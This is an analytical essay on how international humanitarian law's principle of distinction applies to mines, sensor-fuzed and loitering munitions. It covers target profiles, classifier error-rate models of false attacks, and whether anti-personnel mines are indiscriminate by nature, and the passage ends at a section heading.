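# Sensor-triggered weapons and the principle of distinction: mines, sensor-fuzed munitions, loitering munitions and learned target recognition

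## Weapons that fire on a sensor reading, and the law of distinction

A sensor-triggered weapon applies force when its own sensor data meet a set condition, without a person choosing the individual target. Land mines and naval mines work this way, as do some submunitions released by shells and bombs and some flying munitions that circle over an area before they strike. The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. When a sensor-triggered weapon is used, no person applies this principle at the moment of the strike.

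Suppose an enemy tank's tracks narrowly miss an anti-vehicle mine that soldiers have buried in a road, and an hour later a bus carrying civilians sets it off. It is unclear who decided that the bus counted as a target. Engineers built the trigger to respond to a heavy vehicle, and a commander chose the road and the day, but neither had this bus in mind, and nobody was watching when it came.

The main parties to the legal debate agree that the decision to attack has to be a person's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which first appeared in October 2025, holds that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. The United States opposes the new treaty rules that the ICRC wants, but its 2024 submission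 to the United Nations also places legal duties on the party or person using the weapon, and says the law does not require the weapon to make legal determinations. On this view, the people who laid the mine did decide about the bus, because they decided in advance about every heavy vehicle that might use the road while the mine was live.

### The families of weapon

Land mines are the most familiar type of sensor-triggered weapon. States regulate them under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition on, under or near the ground that is meant to explode at "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". Mines are victim-activated, meaning that the person or vehicle struck by the explosion also sets it off. Anti-personnel mines respond to people, while anti-vehicle mines need a stronger stimulus, such as the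 weight of a truck.

Naval mines pose the same problem at sea, with merchant ships instead of buses. Contact mines, the older type, explode when a hull touches them. Influence mines respond to the magnetic field, sound or change in water pressure that a passing ship produces. Amended Protocol II does not cover anti-ship mines, and the main treaty on them is still a 1907 Hague convention, which deals with contact mines.

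A sensor-fuzed submunition is a small munition that a shell or bomb releases over the target area. It scans the ground as it descends and fires only if it detects a match for its intended type of target, typically an armoured vehicle. It searches a limited area for a short time, soon after someone has decided to fire at that area, whereas a mine may wait for years.

Loitering munitions are expendable flying weapons that wait or search over an area before they strike. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the standard example, the Israeli Harpy. An operator launches it into a preset area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, so the ICRC counts only "certain" loitering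 munitions as autonomous weapons.

Some defensive systems on ships, bases and vehicles also fire on a sensor reading. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and is now used by more than twenty other states. These systems mostly engage incoming missiles, and a human supervisor can usually intervene. They raise the bus problem much less often, because an incoming missile is always a military objective.

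A command-detonated charge can lie in the same road as a mine and do the same damage, but a person watches the road and fires it, and so chooses the target. Amended Protocol II classes munitions that someone sets off by hand or by remote control separately, as "other devices". Some munitions can be fired either by a person or by a sensor, and their classification depends on which mode is used.

Guided weapons also fall outside the term when a person has already chosen the target. A cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target. An anti-radiation missile fired at a particular air-defence radar uses a sensor, but only to improve its aim at the radar someone chose. US policy calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the Harpy also homes on radar emissions. Sari notes that an operator makes the missile more like the Harpy by widening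 its release settings so that it may attack any radar of a given type within a search area.

### The rules

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

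Under Article 50, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, or to one of a few related groups, is a civilian. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Soldiers can also regain protection, because Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A bus would qualify if an army were using it to carry troops to the front, and would normally cease to qualify once it returned to its ordinary route. When there is doubt, Article 52 presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not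 in military use. A pressure trigger registers weight, which is much the same whether a loaded bus is carrying troops or civilians. The ICRC concludes that users should confine autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike, which in practice means objects that are military by nature.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it defines as attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon or method that cannot be so directed, and attacks with a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Under a related rule, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal use, it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or its effects cannot be limited. According to the ICRC, the rule on attacks applies to the circumstances in which the attack takes place,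 while the rule on weapons applies to all the normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use. If one commander lays anti-vehicle mines on a track inside a fenced military zone and another lays identical mines on a bus route, a lawyer could object to the second attack without condemning the mine.

Article 57 sets out the precautions required of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, which is the duty of target verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i). They must also choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. That last duty depends on someone being able to see the target and call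 off the strike. On the mined road there is no such person when the bus arrives, so any care for its passengers has to be taken earlier, in the choice of the mine, the place and the period.

Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must then determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". This legal review is especially important for a sensor-triggered weapon because it lets lawyers examine the trigger before the weapon is used.

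The Protocol binds the more than 170 states that have joined it. The United States signed but has not ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties either. Customary international law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, binds those countries too. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction as Rules 1 and 7, target verification as Rule 16 and the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature as Rule 71. It is less certain that the review duty and the presumption in cases of doubt are customary law. The United States nevertheless reviews its weapons under its own regulations. Treaties on particular weapons, such as Amended Protocol II, add duties for the states that have accepted them.

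### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

None of these articles mentions autonomy. The phrase "autonomous weapon" comes from a more recent debate, and most definitions of it use the verbs "select" and "engage". The US military's definition, set out in the country's 2024 submission, covers any weapon that, after someone activates it, "can select and engage targets" without further action by the operator. The ICRC's definition is nearly identical but adds the mechanism. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike based on a generalised target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon will apply force.

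A mine in the road appears to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. After a soldier arms it, it explodes when a vehicle meets its trigger condition, with no further human act. The ICRC lists mines, sensor-fuzed munitions and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapons already in use. It calls mines "unsophisticated" examples and adds that a weapon needs no artificial intelligence to qualify.

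US policy uses much the same words but reaches a different result. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, states in paragraph 1.1.b that it does not apply to mines. The version it replaced, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), made the same exception, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still treats the directive as current policy. The exception limits the directive's reach but does not establish that a mine falls outside the definition. In the CCW talks, the United States has given a practical reason for excluding mines, which is that Amended Protocol II already provides a sound legal framework for them. The directive's drafters had Phalanx and the Aegis naval defence system in mind, not mines.

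The United States has also argued that a definition should depend on how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do, not on how sophisticated the machine is, just as the law of war does not depend on whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. This position is reasonable, but it makes it hard to exclude mines on the ground that their triggers are crude.

Sari offers a better argument for leaving them out. Selecting means choosing between alternatives, which requires a set of candidates, some criteria and a preference for one candidate over another. Mines and booby-traps typically have no discriminating criteria, Sari writes, and merely react to a stimulus. This is persuasive for a mine that explodes under any pressure, but less so for an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under a truck but not under a pedestrian, because that mine has a criterion, though a poor one. Sari says the Harpy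 does select, because it checks each emission against its library and attacks a match. It may sometimes have to rank several candidates, but Sari does not make selection depend on that. A weight threshold is a much cruder version of the same check. The Harpy's criterion is far richer, and the Harpy searches for candidates while the mine waits for them, but whether either difference should carry legal weight is open to argument.

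Other definitions are much narrower. British doctrine of 2017, since superseded, reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which excludes every mine and probably everything else then in service. In 2018, by Sari's account, the United Kingdom told the CCW talks that even Phalanx only detects targets that match parameters set by its controller, and does not select them by its own reasoning. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the 2017 wording looks designed to let a government say it has no such weapons. They are also dissatisfied with the usual definition, which covers land mines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles and, read literally, would cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts messages to them. They keep a version of it as a base, to which drafters can add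 terms to suit their purpose. That seems right for mines, because there is little reason for a rule about machine learning to mention them, but it would be odd for a rule about strikes that no person individually approves to leave them out.

States have not settled whether mines count as autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) negotiates under the CCW, and its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies under that draft if a human has set the parameters of the target, which would seem to include mines, but the draft also reserves the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Sari reports that the group widely regards mines as outside its subject. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems*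 (2025) rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are a class of weapons like land mines or drones, and applies the term to any system that its users set to select and engage targets without human intervention. In November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to continue talks and left open whether any future measures would bind them.

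The label changes little for the passengers on the bus, since distinction and precautions apply to the mine under either name. The history of these older weapons is also useful because a trigger that fires on some readings and not others is a classifier, sorting whatever it senses into targets and everything else. Governments have argued about such triggers for decades, and many have banned some of the weapons and attached conditions to others. What did those bans and conditions require of the classifier?

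## The trigger as a classifier, and how often it is wrong

A rule about triggers has to describe what sets them off, which is always simpler than the target their users have in mind. *Target Profiles* (Moyes, 2019) presents a model of triggering that covers every weapon discussed so far. Richard Moyes wrote the paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons and shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews.

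A sensor-triggered weapon can be modelled as three steps. Sensors produce data about the weapon's surroundings, a mechanism or program analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result meets set conditions. No person takes part while these steps run. In a simple anti-personnel mine, the pressure plate is the sensor, a spring does the analysis by giving way under a large enough load, and the explosion is the force. In a loitering munition, a computer does the analysis.

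Moyes contrasts sensor-triggered weapons, which apply force to a "what", with guns, artillery shells and ordinary bombs, which apply force to a "where and when". A gunner with the right coordinates can hit a tank, a bridge or an empty field without the shell needing a description of any of them. Nobody specifies the place and moment of a sensor-triggered weapon's strike, so the weapon has to carry a description of its target in terms its sensors can measure. This description, the target profile, divides everything the sensors encounter into targets and non-targets.

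### What four triggers respond to

The sensor limits what a target profile can include. If a weapon measures only pressure, its designers have to define the target as an amount of pressure.

| Trigger | What it measures | Condition for firing | Class that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure plate | Load on the plate | Load above a set limit | Things heavier than the limit |
| Magnetic fuze | Change in the surrounding magnetic field | Change above a set size | Large pieces of steel passing close by |
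| Heat-and-shape scanner | Warmth and outline of objects below | Close enough match to a stored pattern | Warm objects about the size and shape of a vehicle |
| Radar-emission seeker | Incoming radar pulses | Close enough match to an entry in a stored library | Transmitters that resemble a listed type |

All four classes are physical, as is everything on the ICRC's longer list of what such sensors measure, which includes light, movement, speed and sound. The list does not include whether something is a military objective.

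Triggers differ greatly in how closely the objects that set them off match the intended target. Moyes gives illustrative thresholds of 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kg for an anti-vehicle mine, although real models vary. Most children and many animals exceed the lower threshold, as soldiers do, and tractors and buses exceed the higher one, as tanks do. A magnetic fuze would not respond to cattle, however heavy, but a tractor could set it off just as an armoured car could.

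Moyes imagines a weapon that responds to any warm vehicle engine, which a commander wants to use against armoured vehicles. A civilian car with its engine running would also trigger it. If the developers tested the trigger only on armoured vehicles, they could truthfully tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. But the commander would not know what else it attacks, and so could not judge whether it would be lawful to use the weapon on a particular street.

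Radar emissions are a much closer fit, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. Moyes's example of a close fit is a weapon tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which hardly anything else would match. But a state might use the same model of radar for both air defence and civil air traffic, and the pulses from both sites would look the same.

Moyes draws two overlapping circles, one for the things users intend to attack and one for the things that match the profile. A very narrow profile excludes some intended targets, and a crude one includes more things that users do not intend to attack. A profile can only approximate what its users intend, and the more objects a weapon encounters, the more likely it is that the mismatch will matter. In *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast from the same organisation (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes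 describes a profile as a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". Users therefore have to limit the weapon to places and periods in which those assumptions hold.

### From a physical match to a legal status

Judging from a sensor reading that something is a lawful target takes two inferences, and either can fail. The first is from the reading to the kind of object, and the second is from the kind of object to its legal status.

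Sari gives an example of the first problem. Lawyers can agree that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but that doesn't establish that a sensor has detected a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The bus from the previous section illustrates the other problem. A trigger could recognise buses perfectly without detecting whether this one was carrying troops or schoolchildren.

The two problems need different remedies. For changes of status, the ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Earlier drafts in the CCW talks contained this restriction, but later drafts omit it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restore it.

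Such a restriction would remove much of the doubt about status, but it would not stop a sensor from mistaking one kind of object for another. Minor and colleagues point out that even missile defence systems have struck civilian aircraft that fell within their target profiles. Minor regards these cases as unusual, because operators normally keep such systems under tight limits of time and space. Correctly identifying an object also does not settle whether an attack would be lawful. A tank remains a military objective while its crew climbs out to surrender, but the crew is then hors de combat, and a heat sensor would still detect the warm engine.

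One proposed remedy is to give the weapon a second profile, for things it must not attack. It would then fire on a warm vehicle unless it also detected, say, a medical emblem. Moyes objects that this reverses the legal presumption of civilian status, because a list of exceptions protects only people and objects that display a recognisable sign. The remedy would also be hard to apply, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, their markings are not always visible, and a commander would have to predict how two imperfect profiles would interact.

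Moyes is more comfortable with a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided the crew does not supervise it less closely as a result. This seems the right limit. An exclusion profile may spare some people if it is added to a weapon that would have been lawful to use without it. It becomes dangerous when a commander relies on it to justify using the weapon somewhere new, so Moyes suggests that users leave such features out when estimating civilian harm.

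### Two errors and one threshold

A trigger can fire on something that is not a lawful target, or fail to fire on something that is. Engineers record both errors in a confusion matrix, a table that compares what each object was with how the classifier labeled it. Jacques (2002), an officer who taught at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, uses one in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* to describe a type of loitering munition that American military laboratories were then developing. The munition would search a large area for vehicles such as missile launchers and destroy itself attacking the first object it classified as a target.

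The matrix below uses the figures for the worked example later in this section.

| | Munition meets a real target | Munition meets a false target |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| It flies on | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Each column adds up to one, because the munition must do one or the other. A perfect classifier would have 1 and 0 in the top row.

The meaning of a matrix like this depends on how its columns are defined. Jacques defines a false target as anything that might fool the recognition software, such as an object of similar size and shape. This includes civilian lorries, but also decoys, rocks and, if the mission is to find one particular target, other enemy vehicles. Jacques notes that an analyst can estimate the expected harm to civilian vehicles by giving them their own columns.

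The choice of headings matters just as much for a mine. If engineers test a pressure plate as a detector of heavy vehicles, a bus that sets it off counts as a success. The same event is a false attack if the headings are legal categories, and the chance of a false attack on a loaded bus is close to 1. However, engineers could not fill in a matrix with only legal headings on a test range, because an object's legal status can depend on who is using it that day.

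Most triggers have a threshold that engineers can move. Software that compares an image with a stored pattern produces some measure of resemblance, and the threshold is the degree of resemblance at which the weapon attacks. A stricter threshold prevents some false attacks but makes the munition miss more real targets, and a looser one does the opposite. The curve that plots one rate against the other is known as a receiver operating characteristic. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use a simple formula for it:

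p = r / (c − (c − 1)·r)

Here r is the chance that the munition recognises a real target it meets, p is the chance that it attacks a false one, and c measures the quality of the sensor and software. At c = 1, p equals r, so the munition is no better than chance at telling real targets from false ones. Kish and colleagues set c at 100 in all their examples. At that quality, a munition with a threshold set to recognise half of the real targets also attacks 1% of the false ones. The share of false targets attacked rises to 3.8% if the munition recognises 80% of real targets, 8.3% if it recognises 90%, and about 50% if it recognises 99%.

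Adjusting the trigger's threshold to catch the last few real targets causes many more false attacks. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, and reducing both missed targets and false attacks requires a better sensor, better software or a longer look at each object.

### The false target attack rate

How often a weapon attacks the wrong thing depends on both the chance of a false attack at each encounter and how many wrong things it encounters. Jacques's model combines the two.

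Suppose that one real target lies somewhere in the search area, with every position equally likely, and that false targets lie scattered at random around it. Let η be the average number of false targets per square kilometre, and p the chance that the munition attacks one when it meets it. Then

α = η·p

is the false target attack rate, the expected number of attacks on false targets per square kilometre searched. A munition that destroys itself can make only one attack, so α counts the attacks it would make if it could carry on.

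Over an area A, the expected number of false attacks is αA. Jacques assumes that false targets follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent events scattered at random. The chance of no false attack at all is then

exp(−αA)

To strike the real target, the munition has to reach it before it wastes itself on something else. That is nearly certain if the target lies near the start of the search and least likely if it lies at the far end. Averaging over all the possible positions gives

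(1 − exp(−αA)) / (αA)

as the chance of reaching the target before any false attack.

A flight can end in three ways. The munition attacks the real target if it reaches and recognises it, which has probability r multiplied by the last expression. It attacks nothing if it fails to recognise the real target and makes no false attack anywhere in the area, which has probability (1 − r)·exp(−αA). Otherwise it attacks a false target. The table gives these probabilities for a search area of 50 km², with p = 0.01 and r = 0.8, in two places that differ only in how many false targets they contain.

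| Step | One false target per km² | Ten false targets per km² |
|---|---|---|
| α = η·p | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| αA | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| No false attack in the whole area: exp(−αA) | 0.6065 | 0.0067 |
| Reaches the real target: (1 − exp(−αA))/(αA) | 0.3935 / 0.5 = 0.787 | 0.9933 / 5 = 0.199 |
| Attacks the real target | 0.8 × 0.787 = 63% | 0.8 × 0.199 = 16% |
| Attacks nothing | 0.2 × 0.6065 = 12% | 0.2 × 0.0067 = 0.1% |
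| Attacks a false target | 25% | 84% |

Both columns use the same classifier, which leaves 99 out of every 100 false targets alone. A manufacturer could fairly advertise this as 99% accuracy on false targets. The emptier search area has about 50 false targets, and the munition attacks one of them on a quarter of its flights. The busier area has about 500, and the munition attacks one on five flights out of six.

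Accuracy in use therefore depends on both the weapon and the place. Jacques notes that a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will have a far lower false target attack rate than a search for a command van around a highway intersection. To bring the busier place back to 25%, engineers would have to cut p from 0.01 to 0.001. Planners could instead keep the existing munition if they knew the target's location to within 5 km² and searched only there, because the result depends only on the product of η, p and A.

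If the intelligence is mistaken and the area contains no real target, the chance of a false attack is 1 − exp(−αA), which is 39% in the emptier place and over 99% in the busier one. Having many real targets makes a false attack less likely, because the munition tends to meet one of them first. Jacques also models this case, and with one real target for every ten square kilometres, the chance of a false attack falls to about 11% in the emptier place and 56% in the busier one.

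The two errors also interact, because a munition that fails to recognise its target flies on and meets more false targets. If it always recognised the real target in the emptier place, the chance of a false attack would fall from 25% to 21%, with no change in p. For a weapon that keeps searching, missing a tank is therefore a small risk to civilians as well as a military loss.

This calculation helps quantify the contrast in the previous section between identical mines on a bus route and in a fenced military zone. For a loaded bus, p is close to 1 in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the number of buses. A mine does not search an area, so a similar calculation for mines uses the number of civilian vehicles that pass over the mine each day instead of their density, and time instead of area. A commander cannot determine the error rate of a mine or a weapon that searches an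 area from its specification. Moyes reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He suggests that users should have a duty to understand which unintended objects match the weapon's target profile, and that states could prohibit the weapon's use where matching civilian and military objects are intermingled.

### What the model assumes

The figures above illustrate how the rate behaves and do not describe any particular weapon. To apply the model, planners would need values for p and η, both of which are hard to obtain.

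Jacques expects p to come mostly from test flights in which an aircraft carries the sensor over real terrain. Such tests can overstate a classifier's accuracy. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on the legal review of weapons, cites a 2008 report for the US Department of Defense as evidence that target recognition systems that worked in the laboratory were unreliable in the field, where they had to process real data instead of "unrealistic controlled data". Establishing a probability as small as 0.01 also takes many trials.

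The density of false targets is probably the harder figure to get. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a master's thesis from the same institute, says planners can readily take it from battlefield intelligence such as an order of battle, which lists the enemy's forces. That list might help with decoys, but it would not include farm lorries, and the number of lorries on a road can change within an hour.

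The Poisson distribution assumes that false targets occur independently of one another. But civilian traffic often comes in groups, such as a relief convoy or a column of people leaving a town, so the number on a given day can be further from the average than the model predicts. The model also uses the same p for every false target of a given type, although Jacques notes that recognition varies with the sensor's viewing angle. Kish and Rosario also assume that the real target does not move and that the munition covers the area exactly once.

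Errors can also be correlated between weapons. Jacques gives an example with three types of false target, which make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the total and which a munition attacks with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The overall probability of attacking a false target is therefore 0.1. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, however, the object is more likely to be of the third type, and the probability that a second munition with an identical sensor makes the same mistake rises to 0.145. This matters for schemes in which a second munition must confirm a target before either attacks. If their errors were independent, both would misidentify 1% of false targets. In Jacques's example both misidentify 1.45%, and the figure would be higher if they viewed the object in the same conditions.

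Jacques compared the formulas with a computer simulation in several cases and found that they differed by at most 5.5%. Rosario reports two further checks, a more detailed simulation and an experiment in which a remote-controlled car with a camera looked for coloured shapes. These checks are good evidence that the mathematics follows from the assumptions, but much weaker evidence that the assumptions would hold on a road full of traffic.

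For legal purposes, the model's largest omission is harm. In the model, an attack on a rock counts the same as an attack on a bus. A low α in a place where most false targets are buses could therefore be worse than a high α in a desert littered with wrecks. The model also assumes that the real target is still lawful to attack when the munition arrives.

### Putting a cap on false attacks

The later work from the Air Force Institute of Technology optimises the threshold. A planner wants a high chance of attacking the real target and a low chance of attacking a false one, but these goals conflict. Kish and colleagues therefore cap the chance of a false attack over the whole flight and look for the threshold that gives the highest chance of attacking the real target within that cap. Rosario solves the same problem in more detail for the case of one real target. Rosario explains that a false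 attack wastes a munition and that the false target might be a hospital.

In their shared example, a munition meets an average of 25 false targets during its search, and c = 100. The first two rows of the table are their results, and the other two follow from the same formulas.

| Cap on false attacks | Best setting of r | Chance of attacking the real target | Chance of attacking a false target |
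|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 54% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 32% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 18% | 5% |

With no cap on false attacks, the munition attacks a false target on nearly a third of flights at the setting that is best for the mission. A planner who cares only about hitting the target already has a reason to limit false attacks, because each one uses up the munition, but the table shows that this reason alone leaves the rate far higher than most people would be comfortable with. A 20% cap lowers the false-attack rate by 12 percentage points and the success rate by about 5. Tighter caps give up more success for each further point of reduction, and at 5% the munition fails to attack its target on more than four flights out of five. With this sensor and this many false targets, adjusting the threshold alone cannot make the weapon both safe and useful.

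A cap is also only as reliable as the estimate of false targets used to set it. If a planner chose the setting for a 20% cap expecting an average of 25 false targets, and the munition met an average of 50, the chance of a false attack would be 35% under the formulas. Rosario therefore advises planners who are unsure of the number to overestimate it, which keeps the true chance below the cap. Rosario also suggests that commanders could require a minimum ratio of c to the expected number of false targets, possibly 4. The example in the table has a ratio of exactly 4, so a force that adopted this rule without also setting a cap could be accepting a false attack on 32% of flights.

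Kish and colleagues then let the threshold change during the flight. The best schedule starts strict and loosens as time runs out, because a single-use munition that finds nothing is lost anyway. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. A tighter cap makes the schedule flatter, but with a loose cap the same civilian lorry is in more danger near the end of the flight than at the start.

This is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to verify targets. A munition nearing the end of its flight is not evidence that an object is military, even though what verification is feasible can vary with the circumstances. Giving up the tactic would also reduce effectiveness only slightly, since in this example the changing threshold improves the chance of attacking the real target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed threshold.

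A changing threshold helps far more when planners know roughly where the target is. Kish and colleagues consider a target that is probably near a known point, and a munition that spirals outwards from there to a distance well beyond any likely position. With a fixed threshold, meeting a 20% cap requires such a strict setting that the munition attacks the real target on only about 6% of flights. The munition does much better with a threshold that starts out usable and then, beyond a certain distance, prevents any attack. Planners can therefore use the calculation to decide how far to search. In this case, searching a smaller area protects against false attacks with much less loss of military effectiveness than using a stricter trigger over a large one.

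Kish and colleagues leave the size of the cap to "the designer or mission planner". The law does not set a percentage either, because the duty to verify targets and the rule against excessive civilian harm do not translate into a single number for a weapon. A cap of 20% might be tolerable where the false targets are abandoned wrecks in an empty desert, but it would be very hard to defend on a road used by buses.

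## Anti-personnel mines: when is a weapon indiscriminate by nature?

The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, though it sets no maximum rate of false attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can properly aim it or nobody can limit its effects. Campaigners have long argued that anti-personnel mines fit this definition. If they are right, no army may lay them anywhere; otherwise, the lawfulness of each minefield depends on where it is and how soldiers look after it.

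Both tests come from Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. Subparagraph (b) concerns aim. The usual example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit London but not a chosen building there. Subparagraph (c) concerns effects, and the usual example is a disease released among enemy troops, which would spread to civilians however accurately the attacker delivered it. An army can still misuse a weapon that passes both tests. For example, rifles are lawful, but soldiers who fire them blindly into a crowded market carry out an indiscriminate attack.

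### Nuclear weapons and the Orkan rocket

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that states must "never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". Read literally, this would prohibit almost every weapon, since even a rifle relies on the soldier holding it to make that distinction. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who dissented on other points, gave a more usable test, under which a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is "incapable of being targeted at a military objective only".

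The United Kingdom had told the court that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might harm few civilians. The judges were not persuaded by such examples and thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but they would not hold that it was unlawful in every circumstance.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered a much smaller weapon in the case of Milan Martić, who led the breakaway Serb authorities in Croatia. On 2 and 3 May 1995 his forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The Orkan is unguided, and each of these rockets scattered 288 bomblets. The forces fired from near the limit of the rocket's 50 km range, where it could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. In 2007 the trial judges found the Orkan "incapable of hitting specific targets" and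 called it an indiscriminate weapon.

But the judges based that finding on both the rocket's characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance". The rocket's scatter is a property of the weapon, but the range and the city were particular to the attack. If Martić's forces had fired the same rocket from much closer at tanks in open country, it would have been far harder to condemn. Neither case involved mines, but both raise the question that decides the argument about mines, which is how much weight to give careful uses that are possible but rare.

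### The argument from the footstep

The case against the anti-personnel mine runs as follows.

1. A weapon is unlawful if, in its normal use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective.
2. Nobody aims a mine at the person it strikes. Once soldiers have armed it, only its trigger separates the people it strikes from the people it spares.
3. The trigger responds to a footstep.
4. A civilian's footstep is much the same as a soldier's.
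5. The trigger therefore cannot separate soldiers from civilians.
6. So nobody can direct the mine at a specific military objective, and it is unlawful.

Premises 3 and 4 are hard to dispute for ordinary mines. Moyes's illustrative threshold of 10 kg is realistic, since the ICRC's *Views and recommendations on improvised explosive devices* (2019) cites reports that improvised pressure plates often respond to that weight. A young child would set one off, and so would a wounded soldier who is hors de combat and crawling back to safety.

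The step from 5 to 6 is the doubtful one. An artillery shell cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it is lawful because a gunner aims it. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, which implies that nobody aims a mine as a gunner aims a shell.

Defenders of mines reply that the soldiers who lay them distinguish between combatants and civilians when they choose the ground. Article 3(8) of Amended Protocol II supports them, because it treats placement as a form of aim and prohibits placing mines that are not on, or directed against, a military objective. Several states, including the United Kingdom, hold that a piece of land can be a military objective, such as a mountain pass that the enemy needs. Although the trigger still cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, fences and signs keep civilians off the mined ground, guards turn back those who ignore them, and records allow the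 army to find and remove the mines later.

In principle, if a mine is equally likely to fire on anyone who steps on it, the proportion of civilians among its victims will match the proportion among people who walk where it is laid. That proportion could be close to zero behind a guarded fence on a military border, but it is close to one on a village path. After a war it approaches one almost everywhere, because the soldiers have left.

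Critics respond with casualty data. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives the latest count from Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, at least 84% of them civilians. For 2024, the Monitor counted 6,279 casualties, of whom 90% were civilians and almost half were children, according to UN News (2025).

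These totals are an imperfect measure of the effects of anti-personnel mines. They also include casualties from anti-vehicle mines, cluster munition remnants and other unexploded ordnance, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). Figures for Myanmar are a closer measure, because anti-personnel mines caused two-thirds of the 2,029 casualties there in 2024. Civilians made up 86% of the victims, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. The true share of soldiers is probably somewhat higher than reported, because armies at war have reasons to conceal their losses.

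The figures also do not separate fenced minefields from unfenced ones. But because fencing is not normal, this gap only weakly supports the argument that the figures record the misuse of a lawful weapon. In Ukraine, artillery, rockets, helicopters and drones now lay most mines, according to UN News (2026), and an army cannot easily fence ground that it has mined from several kilometres away. An existing fence also needs guards, who leave when the front moves. Article 5 of Amended Protocol II excuses a party from guarding and fencing a minefield if enemy action has forced it out of the area.

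The test concerns a weapon's normal use, and on this evidence anti-personnel mines as most forces now lay them fail it. Mines in a permanently guarded border strip could pass. Customary law does not ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's study of that law notes that some states have called them indiscriminate, but finds too little agreement to conclude that they are unlawful for that reason. Rule 81 of the study instead requires anyone who uses landmines to take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects.

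### Restriction and prohibition

Since the general rule does not settle the matter, states have dealt with it by treaty, in two different ways.

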